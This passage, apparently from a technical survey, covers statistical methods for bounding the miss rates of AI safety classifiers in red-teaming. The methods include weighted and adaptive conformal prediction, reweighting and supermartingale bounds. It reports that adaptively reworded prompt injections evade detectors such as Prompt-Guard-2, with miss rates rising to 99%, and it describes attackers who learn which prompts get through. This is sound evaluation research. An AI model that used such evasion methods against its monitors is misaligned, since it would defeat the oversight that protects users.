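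Barber and colleagues tested weighting on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a coverage target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, and the weighted version with ρ = 0.99 covered 89.0%. After a random shuffle, which restores exchangeability, the standard method covered 89.9%. Weighting left a larger shortfall when the test data came from a different region. For the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Coverage was 74.3% with equal weights and 82.0% with weights that favoured demographically similar counties, still well below 90%.

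The weights in the theorem cannot depend on the results, so an evaluator may not reduce a prompt's weight because it turned out to be a miss. A different theory covers weights computed from known selection probabilities.

The theorem also extends to graded losses. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, consider losses between A and B that never rise as the classifier becomes more cautious. They choose the setting as in conformal risk control, but with a weighted average of the calibration losses, and prove that

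expected loss on the new example ≤ α + (B − A) × (the same weighted sum of distances).

For harm graded from 0 to 1, a sum of 0.19 again raises a limit of 0.05 to 0.24. If the developer counts one especially dangerous kind of miss as 10, the amount added to the limit becomes 1.9, however rare that kind is. Farinhas and colleagues also derive the weights ρᵏ by spreading the weights as evenly as possible while keeping the lost coverage small, assuming that the distance grows steadily with age.

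### Measuring the distance

Whether a prompt is a miss depends only on its score and the calibration scores, so the theorem remains true if we replace distances between prompts with distances between scores. The distances between scores are never larger, because a scoring rule gives each prompt only one score and may give different prompts the same score, so the bound is never looser. For example, the sources with 5% and 50% of kind B are 0.45 apart as sources of prompts. If the classifier gave both kinds the same distribution of scores, the distance between the sources' scores would be zero and the guarantee would be intact.

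An adaptive attacker can make even the score distance large by learning which prompts get through and sending mostly those. In Kaur's example, the miss rate is 1% on the test source and 99% in deployment, so the score distance is at least 0.98. Subtracting that from 95% coverage leaves no guarantee, which is correct because the classifier catches almost none of these attacks.

The distance cannot be estimated from the calibration data, because they contain no examples from the new source. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could detect from a particular data set that coverage is likely to fail.

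Samples from the new source are of limited help. Correia and Louizos consider total variation distance impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities, so they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. One of their bounds needs labelled examples from the new source, but with enough of those a developer could recalibrate instead. Their method therefore relies on a looser bound that needs only unlabelled examples, since the classifier can compute a score for every possible label and the true label must be one of them. Both bounds limit the coverage gap averaged over all error limits from 0 to 100%, so the gap could average 1 point and still be 10 points at a 5% limit. They also derive bounds for a single limit. However, a sample from the new source represents only the attackers who produced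 it.

### How large real shifts are

Attack shift can be far larger than 0.1. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then kept that threshold for every other source.

| Test source | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
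|---|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rate** | | | |
| Calibration collection | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts in a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Calibration collection | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
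| Task-changing instructions inserted in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

A conformal threshold for a 1% false-alarm limit would be nearly the same as the one Biswas used, so the false-alarm rates show what happens to such a limit when the data shift. ProtectAI-v2's rate rose from 1% on one harmless source to 46% on another. An event's probability can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, so that distance is at least 0.45 between the score distributions of the two sources.

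The threshold was not set to control the miss rates. Before any shift, all three detectors missed more than half of the attacks in the calibration collection. They missed far fewer after the move to jailbreaks. The miss rate for ProtectAI-v2 fell by 41 points, so the score distance is at least 0.41. Because total variation distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, the swap theorem would have allowed for a large loss even though the detector improved.

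Biswas also trained a classifier to distinguish the calibration attacks from those in each other collection using only their text. Its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00, even for the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. An AUROC of 0.99 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.86, so a guarantee based on the distance between prompt distributions would have been useless for all of these shifts.

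Attackers who respond to the detector make the shift worse. When an automated system reworded 91 injections to lower their scores, the miss rate of the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model rose from 59% to 99%, and that of ProtectAI-v2 rose from 65% to 87%. The rewording also weakened the attacks against one target model, where 38.5% of the original injections worked, compared with 15.4% of the versions chosen to evade Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% of those chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2. The miss rate for working attacks could therefore differ from the miss rate for all reworded attacks.

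### Calibrating on attacked examples

A developer who can describe an attack in advance can include it in calibration. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study image classifiers whose inputs an attacker can alter slightly. They alter the calibration images too, at a chosen strength. If the attacker uses the same method at the same strength, the altered calibration and test images are exchangeable, and the usual guarantee holds.

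The attacker's strength is normally unknown. Qian and Xing derive an approximate formula in which coverage rises with the strength of the attack used for calibration and falls with the strength of the attack at test time. If a developer with a 90% target accepts coverage between, for example, 88% and 92%, the formula gives the range of test strengths that keep coverage within those limits. According to the formula, calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range upwards without changing its width.

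In experiments on four image datasets, using a simple attack that changes each image in a single step, coverage rose with the calibration strength. But the range of acceptable test strengths also widened, which the formula does not predict. The formula assumes small perturbations and a smooth model and leaves out higher-order terms, so it is not a finite-sample, distribution-free bound.

Text has no obvious counterpart to changing every pixel of an image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. If a developer ran a fixed rewording program on all the calibration prompts, the conformal guarantee would hold for new prompts from the same source that had gone through the same program. It would not cover prompts that an attacker reworded with a different program.

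### Adaptive conformal inference

When the shift is large, sudden and unknown, a fixed threshold has no useful guarantee. An online method can still control the average over a stream of data, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this method, called adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after every result. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a version that works as follows for a classifier with harm scores between 0 and 1.

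Let τ_t be the threshold for harmful prompt t, and let e_t be 1 if the prompt is a miss and 0 if the classifier catches it. The update is

τ_{t+1} = τ_t − η(e_t − α),

where η is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.0475 and each catch raises it by 0.0025. One miss therefore cancels 19 catches, and the threshold can stay in the same region only if about one harmful prompt in twenty is a miss.

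The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. The total change in the threshold after T prompts is −η times the sum of the terms (e_t − α). The threshold also cannot wander far. Once it is at or below 0, the classifier flags everything, so there are no misses and the threshold rises. Once it is above 1, the classifier flags nothing, so every harmful prompt is a miss and the threshold falls. If the threshold starts between 0 and 1, its total change is at most 1 + η, and therefore

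|number of misses − αT| ≤ (1 + η)/η.

If the scores run from 0 to B, the limit is (B + η)/η. For η = 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, the limit is 21. After 500 harmful prompts, the observed miss rate is within 4.2 percentage points of 5%, and after 10,000 it is within 0.21 percentage points.

This derivation uses no probability. The guarantee holds for every sequence, even one chosen by what *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) calls a "malicious adversary". It holds even if the attacker knows the current threshold and every earlier result. However, it covers only the average over the prompts that arrived.

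An attacker can make that average almost useless. Suppose the attacker has found a harmful prompt with a score of 0 and sends it every time, and the threshold starts at 0.5. The classifier misses the first 11 prompts, which pushes the threshold below 0. The threshold then rises above 0 about once every 20 prompts, the classifier misses one attack, and the threshold drops again. The long-run miss rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but the classifier now also flags almost every harmless prompt.

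A rule can even meet the long-run target without looking at the prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that switches at random between the empty set and a set containing every possible answer. An equivalent safety classifier would flag everything for 19 harmful prompts, flag nothing for the 20th, and repeat. It would miss exactly 5% of harmful prompts in the long run, but its chance of missing any particular one would be either 0% or 100%. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any single time.

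Tightly controlling the average miss rate can also do harm when the data are i.i.d. A classifier that misses each harmful prompt with probability 5% would miss about 50,000 in a million harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 218. Adaptive conformal inference with η = 0.05 keeps the count within 21 of 50,000. It can do this only by repeatedly moving the probability of the next miss above or below 5%.

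Gui and colleagues prove that an algorithm can force the observed miss rate to approach its target as fast as 1/√T on every sequence and still match split conformal prediction on i.i.d. data up to a constant factor. They also prove that any faster convergence makes the chance of a miss on each prompt less accurate. Their algorithm uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the running count of misses would otherwise break the long-run limit.

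All these online methods need the true label after every prompt. A red team can supply labels because it knows which of its prompts are harmful. In deployment, a missed attack looks like an ordinary request. If reviewers check only the prompts that the classifier flags, they never record a miss. Every update then raises the threshold, so the classifier flags fewer and fewer prompts.

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator can learn little about a classifier from the miss rate in a red-team log if the threshold is updated in this way. Over a long campaign, the update rule brings the miss rate close to 5% whether the classifier is good or useless. Good and useless classifiers differ in their false-alarm rates, which the evaluator has to measure separately on harmless prompts.

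## Reweighting when the prompt selection probabilities are known

An evaluator who knows how likely each prompt was to enter the test, and how likely it is in deployment, can correct for the difference instead of allowing for an unknown amount of drift. Suppose harmful prompts again come in kinds A and B. Testers toss a fair coin to choose the kind of each of 500 prompts, while the harmful traffic is 99% A and 1% B. The log has 250 prompts of each kind, with 1 miss among the A prompts and 26 among the B prompts. The raw miss rate is 5.4%, but the estimate for traffic is

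0.99 × 1/250 + 0.01 × 26/250 = 0.5%.

The same calculation can be done prompt by prompt. Each prompt x gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in traffic)/(probability of x in the test),

which is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for an A prompt and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a B prompt. The weighted misses add up to 1.98 + 26 × 0.02 = 2.5, and 2.5/500 is 0.5%.

Unequal weights reduce the information in the sample. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights), which gives 255 here. If the testers had drawn B 99% of the time, the log would contain about 5 A prompts and 495 B prompts, and its effective sample size would be 5. Red-team logs are often this lopsided because testers concentrate on prompts that are rare in traffic.

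As with clustered prompts, the exact binomial formula is not valid with the effective sample size. The evaluator can instead bound the error rate for each kind of prompt separately, with a failure probability of 2.5% per bound. The bounds are 2.2% for A and 14.9% for B, which combine to a 95% bound of 2.3% for traffic.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses a second exact method, which thins the sample at random. If no weight exceeds b, the evaluator keeps each prompt with probability w(x)/b. About m/b of the m sampled prompts remain, and these are i.i.d. draws from traffic. With b = 1.98, the evaluator keeps every A prompt and about 1% of the B prompts. If that leaves 253 prompts with one miss among them, the exact 95% bound is 1.9%. The evaluator may thin the sample only once, because repeating the draw until the bound looks good would break the guarantee.

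Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that the testers never drew. If they had drawn only A prompts, B's miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the miss rate on traffic could vary by 1 percentage point, or by 30 points if B made up 30% of traffic. Reweighting therefore needs overlap, meaning that every prompt that can occur in deployment has some chance of entering the test. A tiny chance helps little, because if the testers drew B with probability 0.01%, a log of 500 prompts would contain no B prompts 95% of the time.

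### Weighted conformal prediction

The same weights can repair the rank argument behind conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) consider covariate shift, where a new example's input comes from a different distribution than the calibration inputs, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

Let p be the probability density of the calibration source and p′ that of the deployment source, and suppose we see all n + 1 prompts without knowing which is new. If prompt i is the new one, the likelihood of the data is p′(xᵢ) times the product of p over the other prompts. That equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all n + 1 prompts. The product is the same whichever prompt is new, so it cancels, leaving

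Pr(prompt i is the new one) = w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

With equal weights, this share is 1/(n + 1). To limit the miss probability to α, the classifier lets a new prompt through only if that prompt and the calibration prompts with equal or lower harm scores have a combined share of at most α.

Suppose every B prompt in the log of 500 has a lower score than every A prompt. An unweighted 5% threshold would be the 25th lowest score, which belongs to a B prompt. The classifier would then miss about 10% of B prompts and no A prompts, so its miss rate on traffic would be about 0.1%. With weights, the 250 B prompts have a combined share of 1%, and the threshold rises to the 10th lowest score among the A prompts. The miss rate on traffic is then about 4.9%, within the limit, and the classifier raises fewer false alarms. But it now misses every B prompt, so a team worried about B needs a separate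 limit for B prompts.

The guarantee holds at any sample size, on average over calibration sets, and the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when the weights are known. Barber and colleagues use fixed weights for unknown drift, which avoids the need to know the correct weights but loses some coverage.

The method is more conservative when overlap is poor, because it flags any new prompt whose share of the total weight exceeds α, whatever its score. This corresponds to the infinite threshold in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026). If B makes up 1% of traffic but 0.01% of the test source, a B prompt has a weight of 100. With 500 calibration prompts, all of kind A, its share is 17%. The classifier would have to flag every B prompt until the calibration set reached about 1,900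 prompts.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage on unshifted test data and 82.2% after they resampled the test set to favour certain inputs. With the true weights, average coverage on the shifted data was 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did on the unshifted data, because the weights lowered the effective sample size.

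### When earlier results determine the next source

In ordinary covariate shift, the new source does not depend on the calibration data. An adaptive tester breaks this condition by using the first results to decide what to try next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study one round of such feedback, with protein design as their main example. A laboratory measures some proteins drawn at random, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to propose a new protein. The new protein depends on all the earlier results, but the relationship between a protein's sequence and its properties does not change. They call this feedback covariate shift.

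The source now depends on the data, and the weights must account for this. Suppose an automated attacker receives the results of 500 random prompts and then proposes prompt 501. The weight of prompt i is the probability that the attacker would have proposed it given the results of the other 499 prompts and prompt 501, divided by its probability under the original random source. With these weights, the conformal guarantee again holds at any sample size, provided that the attacker's proposals do not depend on the order of the results and that overlap holds for every data set it might receive.

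The calculation can take a lot of computation because it generally requires retraining the model for each of the n + 1 examples and each possible label of the new one, although some simple models need only n + 1 fits. A developer with plenty of data can avoid this by splitting the data. If the attacker learns from one half and the developer calibrates on the other, the new prompt is independent of the calibration prompts, and the ordinary weights apply.

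### Weighting every possible order

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the rank argument works for any joint density of the data if each ordering is weighted in proportion to its likelihood. The argument can therefore apply to a red-teaming campaign, which has many rounds of feedback.

Suppose a program selects two prompts, each of kind A or B. It picks the first prompt's kind with a fair coin. After a miss it stays with the same kind 90% of the time, and after a catch it switches 90% of the time. We know that the log contains a caught A prompt and a missed B prompt, but not which came first. If the caught A prompt came first, the program selects this order with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the missed B prompt came first, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the classifier catches the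 A prompt and misses the B prompt is the same in both orders, so it cancels. The missed B prompt therefore came last with probability 0.45/0.50 = 90%, compared with 50% for exchangeable data.

For n + 1 examples with joint density f, the general formula is

Pr(example i came last) = (sum of f over the orderings that end with example i)/(sum of f over all orderings).

When these probabilities replace the shares in weighted conformal prediction, the coverage guarantee holds at any sample size. Exchangeable data, covariate shift and feedback covariate shift are special cases of this result.

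There are (n + 1)! orderings, or 3.6 million for 10 examples and 2.4 × 10^18 for 20. The evaluator also has to know f, or at least the parts of it that change with the order, which under feedback covariate shift are the selection probabilities. The unknown relation between prompts and outcomes cancels, as in the two-prompt example, so the method is still distribution-free with respect to the outcomes.

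Suppose a campaign starts with n independent prompts from a fixed source and then makes t adaptive choices, using a model that ignores the order of its past data. The number of terms falls to (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t), which is still 52 million for n = 32 and t = 5. Prinster and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that keeps only the selection probabilities from the last d steps. With d = 2, the same example has 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms. The proof covers only the exact weights, so when d is smaller than t, the evidence for the estimate is experimental.

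The first experiments started with 32 labelled proteins and added five more, one at a time, in each of 1,000 repetitions. With d = 2, average coverage stayed above the target at all five steps for both blue and red fluorescence. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target, as did the one-step method at steps 2, 3 and 4. With a neural network and ten steps, estimates using d = 3 or d = 4 kept coverage at the target at every step, but some intervals were infinitely wide. In a third set of experiments, a model chose which examples to have labelled over 70 steps. The weighted method with d = 3 maintained the target coverage on every dataset, while adaptive conformal inference and the other alternatives did not.

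The intervals become infinite when a search is too aggressive. In the extreme case, the tester is deterministic and always makes the same choice after the same history. Usually no other ordering of the log is then possible, so the newest prompt has a share of 100% and the classifier must flag it. The guarantee holds, but it gives no information about the classifier.

### Choosing how far to move from a safe policy

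The same weights can help decide what a system is allowed to do next. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy π₀ whose average loss is known to be at most α, and a new policy π that may perform better but has not been tested. Their method caps the new policy's probability for each action a at β times the old one:

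mixed policy(a) ∝ min(π(a), β π₀(a)).

A small β keeps the mixed policy close to the safe one, and a large β leaves the new policy almost unconstrained. The method raises β in steps. At each step, it estimates the mixed policy's average loss from the data collected under earlier policies, assuming the worst possible loss B for the next action. It stops before this estimate exceeds α. Simply choosing the largest β with an acceptable estimate would favour policies whose risk had been underestimated.

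The theorem limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures the average relative change in β when one calibration example is replaced. With α = 20%, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the limit is 24%. This is a finite-sample result, but it controls only the expected loss and requires exact weights. In practice the method treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, and the theorem does not cover these approximations. In experiments on three datasets, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at its 20% limit. When a small language model proposed molecular sequences without any such control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%.

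*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the approximate weights and the limitation to averages. The method builds a table with a row for each round and a column for each logged example. Each entry is the probability that the round's policy would choose that example's action. The Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns repeatedly until each one adds up to 1, and the last row approximates each example's share. The table uses the policies that actually ran, so the method does not recalculate how a different history would have changed them.

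To get a high-probability guarantee, the method simulates the largest amount by which it might underestimate the risk of any candidate policy, and adds that amount to every estimate. The guarantee would hold at any sample size if the true size of this error were known, but the simulation only approximates it. The proof is therefore asymptotic, showing that the chance of choosing a policy above the risk limit falls to δ or below as the number of rounds grows. It also requires a fixed, finite list of candidate policies and a minimum probability for every action.

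In a breast cancer task with a 4% limit on missed cancers, the Sinkhorn weights kept the average risk over 500 runs below the limit from the start. Ordinary importance weights, which compare policies one example at a time, needed much more data to do so. The high-probability version had the lowest risk on all three main tasks. One of these, in which a language model answered safety questions, used a fixed series of models, so it tested large shifts but not feedback.

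| Method | What it limits | When the proof applies |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning and the exact binomial bound | Miss rate, with confidence 1 − δ | Any sample size, known and bounded weights |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Average miss probability | Any sample size, known weights |
| One-step feedback weights | Average miss probability | Any sample size, known selection rule |
| Weights for every ordering | Average miss probability | Any sample size, exact weights |
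| Conformal policy control | Expected loss, with an added stability term | Any sample size, exact weights |
| Sinkhorn weights and simulated error | Risk of the chosen policy, with confidence 1 − δ | Only as the number of rounds grows |

### Recording random choices

An evaluator who builds random choices into the test and records their probabilities will know the weights. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, do this for labelling. Their method assumes that prompts are i.i.d. draws from traffic and that having people review all of them would cost too much. For each prompt, a program chooses a probability q and sends the prompt for review with that probability. The choice of q may depend on the prompt and on all earlier results, but q never falls below a set minimum. A miss found with q = 2% counts as 50 misses, to make up for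 the 49 similar ones that reviewers would on average not see.

This design can find the classifier's misses, which a review of flagged prompts alone cannot, because even the prompts that the classifier lets through have some chance of review.

To test whether the rate of misses is below a limit θ, the method starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it, for each prompt, by

1 + λ(θ − (L/q) R).

L is 1 if reviewers label the prompt and 0 otherwise, R is 1 if the prompt is a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake chosen in advance. If the true rate is θ or higher, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the running product again has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every prompt and accept the classifier's setting once the product reaches 20. Here θ limits missed attacks as a share of all traffic. If 1%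 of traffic is harmful, a 5% miss rate among harmful prompts corresponds to θ = 0.05%.

The test needs more prompts when the minimum selection probability is low. With θ = 10% and every prompt reviewed, the product can reach 20 after 29 prompts without a miss. With q = 2% throughout, the largest safe stake is much smaller and the test needs about 1,500 prompts, but only about 30 of them need a label.

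Xu and colleagues found that the best policy reviews prompts in proportion to how uncertain their outcomes are. In simulations and on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, they allowed labels for 30% of the examples. For the same number of labels, policies that reviewed uncertain examples more often found less cautious safe settings than reviewing everything or a random 30%. All the policies kept the rate of safety violations below the 5% limit. The method can also use a model's predictions of the outcomes to reduce noise. Bad predictions make it slower but do not affect the guarantee.

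A language model can supply some of the labels too. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) averages a model's judgements over many examples and corrects that average using the differences between human and model judgements on a smaller set. The method relies less on the model if the model proves inaccurate. In one simulation, the weight on the model's judgements settled near 0.9 when the model agreed with humans 99% of the time, and near zero when it agreed 70% of the time. The examples must be i.i.d., so the method reduces the need for human labels but does not allow for adaptive choice of prompts.

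For red-teaming, the simplest design is to draw each prompt from the target source Q with a fixed probability, such as 20%, and otherwise take it from the adaptive search. With 20%, no prompt can have a weight above 1/0.2 = 5, whatever the search does. Prinster and colleagues suggest a similar mixture, with a small share of the safe policy, to ensure overlap.

If the evaluator fixes the number of random prompts at 100 and the classifier catches them all, the exact binomial bound on the miss rate is 3.0%, whatever happened in the rest of the campaign. The evaluator could instead use the whole log with weights, but this may add little. Suppose 99% of prompts drawn from Q are of kind A and the search tries only kind B. In a log of 500, about 99 prompts are of kind A, each with a weight of 5, and the effective sample size is 101. The 400 prompts chosen by the search help find failures but add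 almost no information about the miss rate on Q.

### What a red team would have to record

An automated attacker can record the probability of selecting each prompt. When a language model generates the prompt, this is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The recorded probability must account for the whole selection procedure, including any filter that rejects prompts before testing. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens can also give some prompts a probability of zero, which violates the overlap condition.

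Long prompts produce extreme weights. If two generators' probabilities differ by 10% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 50-token prompt is 1.1^50, or about 117. It is more practical to have a program choose an attack family with a recorded probability, then write the prompt using the same fixed procedure in both the test and the target source. The probabilities of the text then cancel, so the weight depends only on the family.

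Computing the ordering weights of Prinster and colleagues requires the probability that the attacker would have chosen each prompt after a history that never occurred. A log does not contain these probabilities, so the evaluator has to keep a working copy of the attacker and query it again. If the attacker reads a transcript of its earlier attempts, its choices also depend on the order of those attempts, so the evaluator cannot use the shortcut that reduces the computation to (n + 1)…(n + t) terms.

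Human testers cannot supply these probabilities. Someone who writes a prompt after seeing ten failures does not know how likely they were to choose that exact wording, or what they would have written after ten different results. Testers can still contribute if they write a pool of prompts in advance and a program draws from it with known probabilities. The results then apply to that pool, or to a reweighted version of it.

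The probability of each outcome given the prompt must also stay fixed. Suppose a developer patches the classifier halfway through a campaign and lowers B's miss rate from 10% to 2%. In the two-prompt example, the order "B missed, then A caught" would then involve a different chance of missing B than the reverse order. The outcome probabilities, which the evaluator does not know, would no longer cancel. A change in the labelling rule has the same effect, as does a classifier that becomes stricter with a user after several suspicious requests. Weighting by family also requires the miss rate within each family to be the same in the test as in deployment. If testers write more skilful B prompts than real attackers do, the correct mix of A and B will not give the correct miss rate.

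Finally, the evaluator has to specify the deployment distribution. The feedback methods avoid this by covering the next prompt from the same search, whose probabilities are known. A claim about traffic needs each kind of prompt's share, such as the 99% and 1% used above, and an evaluator may know only a range. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) handles uncertain weights by choosing a threshold that is valid for every weight in the range. In the example with 250 prompts of each kind, suppose B's share of traffic is between 0.5% and 5%. The separate bounds are 2.2% for A and 14.9% for B, so the worst case is a 5% share, which gives a 95% bound of 2.8%. The bound no longer applies if attackers switch to B and push its share above 5%.

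## Bounds on the average error over adaptively chosen prompts

Reweighting needs selection probabilities, which a human tester cannot supply. Without them, an evaluator can instead bound the average miss probability of the prompts the tester actually tried. Such a bound can hold no matter how the tester chooses prompts and decides when to stop. The easiest case to analyse is a tester who plans every prompt's source in advance, so that the miss probabilities differ between prompts but do not depend on the results.

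### Unequal probabilities planned in advance

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently, each from its own source, and prompt i has miss probability p_i. The test with 250 prompts from January and 250 from June is an example. The target rate is the average p̄ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, and S is the number of misses. The variance of S is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)².

The first term on the right is the variance of a binomial count with miss probability p̄. The second term can only reduce it, so unequal probabilities make the count less variable. In the extreme case where the classifier is certain to miss 5 of the 500 prompts and certain to catch the others, the average miss probability is 1% and every test gives exactly 5 misses.

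Unequal probabilities also make a test with no misses less likely than equal probabilities with the same average p̄ would. The chance of no misses is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The bound of 0.6% for 500 prompts with no misses therefore still holds, but now applies to p̄.

*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) extended the comparison to other counts. If k is at least one below the expected number of misses, the chance of k or fewer misses is no higher than in the binomial case. The exact bound U(k) fails only when p̄ exceeds it, so the usual proof works whenever n U(k) is at least k + 1. For 5 misses in 500, n U(k) is 10.5, well above the required 6.

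Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, found that at confidence levels of 75% or more, the exact upper bound is valid for every count of misses except n − 1. For 499 misses in 500, the bound is 99.9897% but should be 99.99%, so its coverage can fall to 94.87%. This matters little for a classifier that catches most attacks. For a lower bound on the miss rate, the exception is a count of one miss. Mattner and Tasto list several papers that overlooked the exception and trace the mistake to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's article. Two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals have no such exception at confidence levels of 50% or more.

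With that one correction, the upper bounds are Buehler-optimal, which means that any other valid bound that never falls as the miss count rises is at least as high at every count. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a formula that works at every confidence level.

The binomial upper bound is also valid, with the same exception, for a sample drawn without replacement, such as one taken from a shuffled file. This is because the number of misses in such a sample has the same distribution as the number in some set of independent trials with unequal probabilities.

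### How a reacting tester breaks the exact bound

For trials that depend on one another, Bancal and Sekatski replace each p_i with the conditional probability given the earlier results. They state without proof that the same intervals bound the average of these probabilities in a single run. A tester who chooses later prompts in response to lucky early results provides a counterexample.

Suppose the tester plans 500 prompts, and each of the first 250 has a 1.2% chance of being a miss. What follows depends on the results:

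- If the classifier catches all 250, the tester fills the other 250 places with prompts that it is certain to catch. The average miss probability is then 0.60%, but the exact bound for no misses in 500 is 0.597%, so the bound is false. This happens with probability 4.9%.
- If the classifier misses exactly one, the tester continues with prompts that each have a 0.7% chance of being a miss. If the classifier catches all of these, the average is 0.95% and the exact bound for one miss is 0.945%, so the bound is false again. This happens with probability 2.6%.

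The "95%" bound is therefore false at least 7.5% of the time, even though n was fixed at 500 from the start. Switching to hopeless prompts once the count is favourable has the same effect as stopping early, because those prompts add no more risk.

### A bound that allows any choice of prompts

A slightly weaker bound survives every strategy of this kind. Let X_t be 1 if prompt t is a miss and 0 if the classifier catches it, and let S be the number of misses so far. As before, p_t is the chance that prompt t is a miss, given everything seen up to that point. Call the sum p₁ + … + p_t the total risk, R. For any positive number λ,

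E[exp(−λX_t) | the past] = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) p_t ≤ exp(−(1 − e^(−λ)) p_t).

The equality only averages the two possible results, and the inequality uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). Moving the right-hand side to the left shows that the factor exp(−λX_t + (1 − e^(−λ)) p_t) has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened earlier. Multiplying these factors together gives

M_t = exp(−λS + (1 − e^(−λ)) R).

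M starts at 1 and is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value.

Ville's inequality, which set the alarm level in the tests for exchangeability, has a short proof. Imagine a gambler whose capital is M, who stops as soon as it reaches 1/δ. A non-negative supermartingale has an expected value of at most 1 under any such stopping rule. If the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability r, the expected capital at that point is at least r/δ, so r is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, M never reaches 1/δ at any time. Taking logarithms gives, for every t at once,

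R < (λS + ln(1/δ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

Dividing by the number of prompts gives a bound on the average of the p_t. Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, proved inequalities of this kind for dependent variables between 0 and 1. By these inequalities, a low observed sum and a high sum of conditional expectations are exponentially unlikely to occur together.

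The proof does not assume independence, a constant error probability or a fixed n. The tester can therefore base each prompt on all the earlier results, for example by trying variants of a successful attack, and can stop at any time. The bound still holds if someone patches the classifier between two prompts, although the average then includes the risks of both versions. The evaluator must choose λ and δ in advance, and the log must include every prompt the tester tried. The same formula applies to harm scores between 0 and 1, because e^(−λx) lies below the line joining its values at x = 0 and x = 1.

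For 5 misses in 500 and λ = 1, the total risk is below (5 + 3.0)/0.632 = 12.6, so the average risk is below 2.53%. The exact bound for i.i.d. prompts is 2.09%. Allowing any adaptive strategy and any stopping rule therefore adds less than half a percentage point to the bound in this example.

If there are no misses, a larger λ gives a lower bound. As λ grows without limit, M becomes e^R until the first miss and 0 afterwards. It is still a supermartingale because (1 − p_t) e^(p_t) is at most 1. With no misses, the total risk is therefore below ln(1/δ), or 3.0 at 95% confidence. This extends the rule of three to prompts chosen in any way and campaigns stopped at any time. Getting the average below 1% takes 300 prompts without a miss, compared with 299 for i.i.d. data.

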